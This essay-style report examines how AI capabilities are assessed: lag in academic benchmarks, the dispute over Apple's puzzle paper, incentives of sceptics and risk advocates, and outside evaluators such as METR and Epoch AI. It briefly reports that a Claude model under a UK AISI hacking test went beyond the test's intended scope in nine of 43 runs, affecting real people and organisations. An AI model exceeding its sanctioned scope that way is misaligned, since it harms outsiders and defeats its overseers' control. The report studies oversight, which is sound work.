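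A paper that tests a model well behind the frontier may still describe that model accurately, and newer models may share the weakness it found. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests on better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also offer a reporting checklist and a web tool for auditing papers, and a large gap strengthens the case for using them, although they published the smaller estimates too.

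### How several handicaps add up

A study can use an old model, choose its cheaper version, turn off reasoning and provide no tools. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the combined effect with the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Their first four reductions give:

| Change | Share of the score kept | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Opus 4.6 at its best settings) | | 80.8% |
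| Less reasoning, and the older Opus 4 | 90% | 72.7% |
| A cheaper type of model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 64.0% |
| A simpler harness, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 33.9% |
| Fewer tools, and OpenAI's GPT-4o | 69% | 23.4% |

Five further changes bring the score down to 9.9%, about an eighth of its starting value. This figure is illustrative, because only the first three reductions come from direct comparisons on this benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six from similar experiments.

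Multiplying the shares assumes that each change does the same damage whatever else has changed, which is unlikely. A harness is partly a way to give a model tools, so multiplying the loss from removing the harness by the loss from removing the tools counts some of the damage twice. Longer reasoning can also make up for some missing tools. Every row of the table involves a different model, so the effect of using an older or weaker one is mixed with the effects of settings. The combined loss could be much smaller than the table implies, or larger if two handicaps make each other worse. It also depends on the task, since tools matter far more for repairing software than for answering a quiz.

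### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which reason before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

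The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on easy versions of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. The models also reasoned for less time as the puzzles neared that difficulty, and giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning." The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and many critics of AI took it as proof that the models could not reason.

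In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) made two main objections. First, the models had to write out every move. At about ten tokens a move, a 15-disk solution needs roughly 328,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solved the 15-disk puzzle instead, several models usually succeeded, though he ran few trials. Second, Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as wrong for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible.

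The second objection is correct. The first, about the token limit, explains failures on only the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, because a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, well below the limit. Lawsen corrected an earlier calculation and conceded that performance collapsed well before the limit, but argued that the models chose to stop early.

Lawsen also pointed out that small errors multiply over a long answer. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes:

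| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A constant error rate per move would look like a sudden collapse, but it doesn't fit all the results. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintained that their main findings still held, because models had mostly failed River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. They rejected tests that let models write programs, comparing them to letting a student use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. That is a fair defence of a study of unaided reasoning, but it is much less relevant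 to someone who wants to know what an AI system can do, since most systems can now run code.

Later experiments gave each side some support. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model reached it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length was not the whole problem. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

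The Apple paper therefore did find a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which struggled to carry out long procedures accurately without tools. But four puzzles were far too little evidence for its larger claim about barriers to reasoning, and that claim became much less plausible when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem some 15 months later. That result does not show whether today's models can write out 255 moves unaided, but anyone who cites the paper as evidence about current AI needs newer results.

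### Why the lag persists

Publication delay is the simplest cause. Gringras and Salahshoor cite typical times between submission and publication of 97 days for scientific reasoning, 189 for medicine and 231 for education. At 12.5 points a year, the best public model improves by about 8 points in 231 days. Researchers also need time before submission to run the tests and write the paper. The Harvard study of emergency diagnosis reached a journal more than a year after its first version appeared.

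Researchers were often already using older models when they ran their tests, which later delays can't explain. Access to the best models costs money, and researchers whose grants don't cover it may settle for a free version. Gringras and Salahshoor think this is plausible but did not measure it. Some researchers also have a good scientific reason to use an old model, which is to reproduce an effect that others found in it.

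Academics may also be rewarded for reporting surprising failures, since a famous system failing a children's puzzle makes a more striking paper than one solving it. If authors chose weak models in order to find failures, papers with negative conclusions should show larger gaps than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found no such difference overall. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers (95% confidence interval: 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). Deliberate selection of old models therefore probably doesn't explain most of the lag, but this result doesn't rule out a preference for failures among editors and readers.

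Researchers also keep citing old models' failures for longer than their successes. Bowman notes that researchers tend to check that a new model can repeat its predecessor's successes, but have less reason to check whether it repeats the failures. A reader who surveys the literature therefore sees the strengths of new models alongside the weaknesses of old ones.

### Proposed remedies

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. These details take a sentence or two and would have prevented many of the misleading citations.

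Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, that covers the exact model version, the dates of testing, the tools, the prompts, the number of runs and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three items, which they estimate would take about two sentences to report: the version, whether the paper's claims concern the best models or a particular type, and whether reasoning was on. A separate document describing the checklist instead lists a missing version or test date as grounds for rejection, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The test date seems too important to leave optional, because without it readers can't work out how far behind the model was.

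A checklist would help readers discount old results. To make results more current, Gringras and Salahshoor also want research funders to pay for access to leading models, and Bowman suggested better software for running existing analyses on new models. If authors published their questions and scoring code, others could repeat a test within days of a model's release, although developers could then train on the questions. Authors could reduce that risk by keeping some questions private and rerunning the test themselves just before publication.

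## What pressures act on sceptics and on those who warn of danger?

Public critics of AI often owe their income or standing to a known position, so they can lose a lot by changing their minds. Sceptics argue that AI is weaker than companies claim, while risk advocates argue that it is becoming dangerously strong. Both groups accuse companies of self-interest but also have something to gain from their own conclusions. Their predictions with specific dates are a better guide than their motives to how far to trust them, and neither group has a clearly better record.

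### What sceptics gain from doubt

Many people dislike AI companies and enjoy reading that the technology doesn't work. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by Luu, examines the record of a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue then rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu suspects that people cite Zitron because he seems to have looked at the numbers, and that his anger helps him attract readers.

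Sceptics who have expressed doubt for years also find it hard to abandon that position. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known sceptic, opens a recent post by recalling that he has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud (Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*). Someone known for such a warning has a reason to notice confirming evidence first, as does someone known for predicting rapid progress.

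People whose work AI can do may also want to play down its abilities. After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the company, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The Mathocalypse* that the group speaks only for its members. In that statement the group is defending its members' occupation, but it objects to the work and doesn't deny that AI can do it.

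Some opponents of AI see any admission that it works as free advertising, or hope that enough disbelief will burst an investment bubble. As Bowman warned, such disbelief leaves people unprepared for stronger systems.

### The strongest sceptical arguments

Marcus's current case is mainly about reliability and money. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) writes that there are "still a zillion things smart people can (usually) do" that machines struggle with, such as not making things up. The November post adds that developers use such similar methods and data that none can keep a lead, so competition drives prices down while training costs rise. Reliability may improve, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. All of this could be true even if AI were very capable, because a product can work well and still lose money.

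In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing label and call language models "synthetic text extruding machines", which produce plausible sentences without meaning anything by them. In their view, people see understanding in the text because fluent language has always come from someone who understood it. This view helps explain why a chatbot can seem wiser than it is, but it is a poor guide to what the systems can do, since a computer-checked proof is correct whether or not the model that wrote it understood anything.

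Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI can do a lot, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predict that its "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". Organisations take years to change how they work, and they adopt new tools most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

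This position fits the evidence of late 2026 better than the other two. Surveys of firms still show small effects, and Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects some to follow if mathematicians absorb the ideas. The main evidence against it is that research inside Anthropic has sped up. But an AI developer can adopt AI much more easily than a hospital can, so that speed-up may not spread quickly.

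### Short timelines and the money for safety

Risk advocates usually gain when danger seems close. Donors and governments are more likely to act on a disaster expected in three years than one expected in thirty, and a forecast of imminent upheaval gets more attention than one of gradual change.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at an AI safety organisation, made this charge in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019). Taylor described an unnamed organisation that expected human-level AI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them could help someone build such AI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor presented the evidence as suggestive rather than as proof.

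In a reply, the blogger Scott Alexander objected to using the word "scam" for people who sincerely report biased reasoning. The distinction matters because a liar could be made to reveal the true estimate, which a sincere but biased forecaster doesn't know. Academics in 2019 also had an incentive not to predict that human-level AI would arrive soon, because they risked looking like cranks.

Anthropic has since justified its redactions from METR's assessment in much the same way as Taylor's unnamed organisation justified keeping its reasons secret. This time an outside evaluator had seen the evidence, so the public has more than the company's word to go on but still can't check the reasoning.

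One group of forecasters has revised its timelines in both directions, which a simple financial motive doesn't explain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that considered the scenario too fast, reports that three of its authors moved towards longer timelines during 2025, and that two of them "snapped back" to shorter ones in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that the reversal came because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

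Some forecasters lengthened their AI timelines in 2025, which they would not have done if they cared only about creating urgency. They may still be biased in subtler ways, for example in which new models they find impressive.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts companies' boasts and repeats them as warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Meta's chief executive keeps promoting to investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control what people buy is also telling investors that its advertising works.

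A Vice podcast applied the idea to warnings about AI, remarking that people say a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study hyped inventions that few people use yet, and neglect technologies that are already causing harm.

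Vinsel's idea is most useful for asking where a warning's evidence comes from. A warning based only on a developer's launch post adds nothing to the post, while one based on outside tests can add something, as the dispute over Mythos illustrates. Calling a warning criti-hype also assumes that the developer's boast is false, which takes separate evidence. If a model can break into well-defended software, a critic who repeats the developer's claim that it can is right.

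### Eight dated predictions

The predictions below had to concern AI's abilities or speed of progress, include a date, and come from someone other than the head of an AI company. All were made before 2026, and each has either a published score or a later measurement to compare it with. Jessica Taylor collected most of them and scored many around the end of 2025 (*2025 in AI predictions*). The others come from Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and from two reviews by risk advocates of their own forecasts: Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

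| Who and when | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: Marcus, 2024 | No AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Sceptic: Marcus, 2025 | No single system able to do more than four of ten set tasks by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Sceptic: Taylor, 2023 | AI in 2025 would probably still fail some word puzzle that people find easy, similar to one Taylor specified | Wrong |
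| Sceptic: Daniel Litt, 2025 | Bet against AI writing top-journal papers in number theory for $100,000 or less each by 2030 | Probably losing |
| Risk advocate: Miles Brundage, 2025 | AI able to cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths during 2025 | Probably wrong |
| Risk advocates: *AI 2027*, 2025 | A set of measurements for 2025 | Too fast |
| Risk advocate: Ryan Greenblatt, 2025 | AI able to do two-week tasks half the time by about the start of 2028 | On course to happen early |
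| Risk advocate: Todd, 2025 | Figures for AI's abilities at the end of 2026 | Too low |

Eight predictions are too few to rank the two groups, and a different eight could give a different impression. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI.

In this small sample, the sceptics did best when they disputed claims that AI would soon match people at everything, and worse when they predicted that AI would lack a particular ability. The risk advocates overestimated AI in some cases and underestimated it in others, which is hard to explain by a desire for urgency alone.

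Brundage may have been early by months rather than years, since Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Greenblatt assumed that the length of tasks AI can do would double about every 170 days. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, the limit would rise from about a working week today to two weeks in the spring of 2027.

The *AI 2027* team found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, and raised this figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the part of the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI in 2027 that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, assuming nobody deliberately slows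 down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. That is a very large change to base mainly on one estimate, especially as METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

### The surprise in mathematics

Sceptics' claims have fared worst in mathematics. Early in 2026, Litt, a mathematician, told Epoch AI that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required." This described the models of the time carefully, but it was soon out of date. In early December, djbinder (2026) found in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. An Anthropic employee working with internal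 Claude models solved one of the 32, the Riemann hypothesis.

djbinder found no support for the argument sceptics might make that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast search can turn up without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Enthusiasts and sceptics can each draw a true headline from OpenAI's October release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. An enthusiast can say that AI fully solved more than 230 open problems for very roughly $100 to $1,000 each, while a sceptic can say that it failed to solve about 94% of the problems it tried. No human mathematician, however, could approach a 6% success rate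 on thousands of open problems across most of mathematics.

Litt's bet now looks hard to win, with more than three years left. The results are much weaker evidence about whether AI can follow the plot of a film, and no evidence about how quickly a bank will reorganise itself.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Someone's motive for making a claim can be a reason to give their word less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can do a certain task. A neutral tester would report success 90% of the time if the model can do it and 10% of the time if it can't, so a report of success should raise the reader's estimate to 90%. A salesperson would report success 95% of the time if the model can do it and 80% of the time if it can't, so the same report should raise the estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about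 54%.

The salesperson's motive makes the report nearly worthless as evidence, so the report should leave the reader's estimate almost unchanged. The motive doesn't justify concluding that the model probably can't do the task.

With the same numbers, the salesperson would admit failure 5% of the time if the model can do the task and 20% of the time if it can't, so an admission should lower the estimate to 20%. Statements against a speaker's interest therefore deserve extra attention. Taylor marked her own 2023 prediction as false and wrote that she had underestimated progress. In its first review, the *AI 2027* team could have led with a more flattering average of 75%, but it led with the lower figure because it thought that was a better indicator.

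Motive matters most when readers can't check a claim, as with a private demonstration or a redacted report, and hardly matters for a proof or a test that anyone can repeat. Marcus argues that Elon Musk's forecasts are always wrong in the direction that raises his share prices, and that reporters should question the motive. Musk's record is the stronger part of the argument. In 2024, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he predicted superhuman ability at anything digital by the end of 2027. But even a poor record is limited evidence because, as Luu notes, a prediction made on reasonable grounds can fail, and one made on bad grounds can come true.

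### Bets and tests agreed with an opponent

Critics become more credible when they say in advance what result would change their minds, ideally one that an opponent helped choose. Offering a bet helps, but the other side has to accept it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered one in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, and Marcus writes that Musk did not respond to two later offers of a million dollars each.

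Brundage did accept, and on 30 December 2024 he and Marcus published ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They include following a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Judges acceptable to both will decide the result.

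At these odds, Brundage should expect to lose money unless the chance of success is above about 91% (20,000 / 22,000). Marcus only needs to think the chance is lower than that, so the bet is much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's doubt. Both have also promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so they are competing for the choice of charity and for their reputations.

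The test is also harder than "eight out of ten" sounds, because three of the tasks require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. An AI that did only the other seven would lose. On 2 September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". That seems too low, since Taylor had thought months earlier that AI could perhaps pass the task about understanding novels. Six days after Marcus's estimate, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, which the judges may have to consider as a possible Nobel-calibre discovery.

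Outside criticism has already improved one task, which requires AI to translate arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. Litt raised the concern that a proof may depend on many earlier papers that nobody has translated. After he discussed this with Ernest Davis, who originally framed the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to 20 papers that rely on existing libraries of formal mathematics or need only a little extra reading. AI has to translate all 20 correctly. Without the restriction on which papers qualify, AI could have failed because of gaps in the libraries, and the result would have been weak evidence about its ability.

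## Can outside evaluators produce estimates that all sides trust?

Marcus and Brundage could agree to let judges settle their bet, but developers, sceptics and regulators have no judge they all accept. The closest candidates are independent evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its claims. Their results are more credible than a developer's own, and developers have sometimes found them unwelcome. But developers now hold much of the most important evidence, and they decide who may see it and how much of it outsiders may publish.

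### What independence requires

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it is allowed to see, who can change its report and who checks its work. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still has a reason to be lenient if the developer can withdraw its access. Even an evaluator with full access can tell the public little if the developer edits the report.

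Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic chose the evaluators it works with, which include METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so its independence is harder to establish than METR's.

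The table compares METR with Epoch AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and sells its data and private tests to businesses.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | Who can change its reports | Who can check its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Itself for public models, the developer for internal data | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Public models, internal data by invitation | METR, but developers may redact non-public information | Outsiders, except where evidence is redacted |
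| Epoch AI | Itself | Donors and clients, including OpenAI | Mainly models on public sale | Epoch AI | Outsiders, except on private test questions |
| AISI | Itself, with the developer's cooperation | British taxpayers | Public models, some with safeguards off | AISI, on terms that are mostly private | Ministers and Parliament |
| Artificial Analysis | Itself | Business customers, some of them AI companies | Mainly models on public sale | Artificial Analysis | Outsiders, on tests with public questions |

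Anyone can test a model that is sold to the public, so Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis can publish a low score without losing access to the developer's next model. But evaluators need the developer's cooperation to study internal models or versions without safeguards.

AISI has shown that a tester in that position may still publish bad news. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published this in August, even though the report embarrassed the institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. But a government tester has its own conflicts of interest, because the government may also want AI companies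 to invest in the country.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's environmental regulator.

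Of 473 factories, 233 were randomly selected for the new system and the others stayed under the old one. Factories in the new system no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians returned to the factories to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

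Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the middle of a bell curve to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

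Auditors who worked under both systems were more accurate under the new one, so incompetence doesn't explain the false readings. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

AI evaluations differ from pollution audits in ways that would probably weaken the effect. A second technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions within days, and rerunning an AI benchmark is almost as easy, but judging how much AI speeds up a company's research takes weeks of access and a lot of interpretation. Gujarat also had many qualified auditors, while few organisations can assess a frontier model, so there would be few to pick from at random. And Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that broke the rules.

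A regulator could still look for suspicious clusters of reported figures just below developers' thresholds. Anthropic's August estimate of a research speed-up just below 2 was only one figure, but a repeated pattern across several developers would be much harder to explain innocently.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rate. An agency's reputation is its main asset, so it should have a strong reason to resist pressure from clients.

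The two largest agencies started charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared their ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing fits the change in who paid, though other changes at Standard & Poor's in 1974 could have contributed.

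The conflict of interest became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US government's inquiry, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of those ratings came from honest mistakes about house prices, but issuers could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. A developer that chooses its own evaluator could do the same, much as developers on Chatbot Arena could test many variants and publish the best.

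### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up a developer's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

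Mowshowitz quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented". This access included analyses of AI speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how good they were.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's version of Epoch AI's index, had risen before and after October 2025. It then combined the result with the interviews and the internal data to reach an overall judgment:

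| Basis of the estimate | Current speed, as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic staff on their own work | About 12 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the analysis, for example by assuming a different distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Across the wider range, a year brings between about 13 months' and almost three years' worth of progress at the old rate.

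METR offered two explanations for why the figure for all developers was lower, at 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and the polls asked a different question, which was how much faster the company's best internal model made people at their own work. Both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and does nothing for the rest, such as waiting for training runs to finish. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50 of the old time, so the company moves about twice as fast. METR's earlier research also gives good reason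 to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's role, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% estimate is therefore much weaker evidence than the measured rise in scores.

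Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, who now works there, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's result merely reflects its expectations.

### What readers lose through redaction

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact any non-public information from METR's published report, and it used that right on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warns that these gaps force readers to take more of its conclusions on trust than it would like.

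The report still has some value despite the redactions. Anthropic could hide the reasons for an unwelcome conclusion, but METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

However, readers can't tell whether another competent evaluator would have reached the same conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to publish. That is plausible, since the public benchmark analysis alone is consistent with values from 1.1 to 2.9, but nobody outside the two organisations can confirm it.

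Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could help rivals move faster, is credible. A rival could learn a good deal from knowing which techniques had produced the largest gains. But Anthropic decides what to remove, and it could give the same reason for removing information that was merely embarrassing. Showing the unredacted report to a second evaluator would allow an independent check of METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors.

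Anthropic also had some control over the questions. Midway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but outsiders lost a chance to compare how the company used its computing power with its public emphasis on safety.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

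A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had more power over a METR report but used less of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or blocked its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change any conclusions.

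METR's best guess in the review was that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. But it considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic probably had less to redact because Jurkovic and colleagues assessed an argument in an existing report, while the November team studied the company's research methods.

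A veto can distort the public record without the developer changing a word of any review. Suppose that half of all reviews are critical and that developers block half of the critical ones. Only a third of the published reviews would then be critical, and evaluators could truthfully state in each one that the developer had made no redactions. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many reviews evaluators had begun.

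Anthropic has since given up some of this power. Under terms it announced on 15 October, six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). However, Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

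### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An evaluator can also lose trust through an undisclosed agreement. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test difficult to cheat on because its problems were unpublished. It first disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's high score on the test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to the arrangement and to complaints that mathematicians had written problems for the test without knowing about OpenAI's support.

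Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except those in a holdout set that Epoch would keep to itself. In January 2025, the project's lead said that this set did not yet exist. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results.

Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to it. Even if OpenAI did, the agreement would not have removed every advantage, because a company that can see the questions can use them to choose between versions of a model without training on them.

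Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organisation had made mistakes. Its contract had limited what it could say, but he wrote that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he promised future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the start. Epoch AI's FrontierMath page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

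There is no good evidence that OpenAI's funding got it a favourable score. When Epoch tested the commercial version of o3 itself, it published a much lower score than the one OpenAI had announced. The secrecy damaged trust more than the funding did, because people who learned of the arrangement late had reason to wonder what else they had not been told.

In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems. Keeping a benchmark private protects against cheating, but it also excludes many of the people who might find such errors, regardless of who funds it.

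### Access, friends and funders

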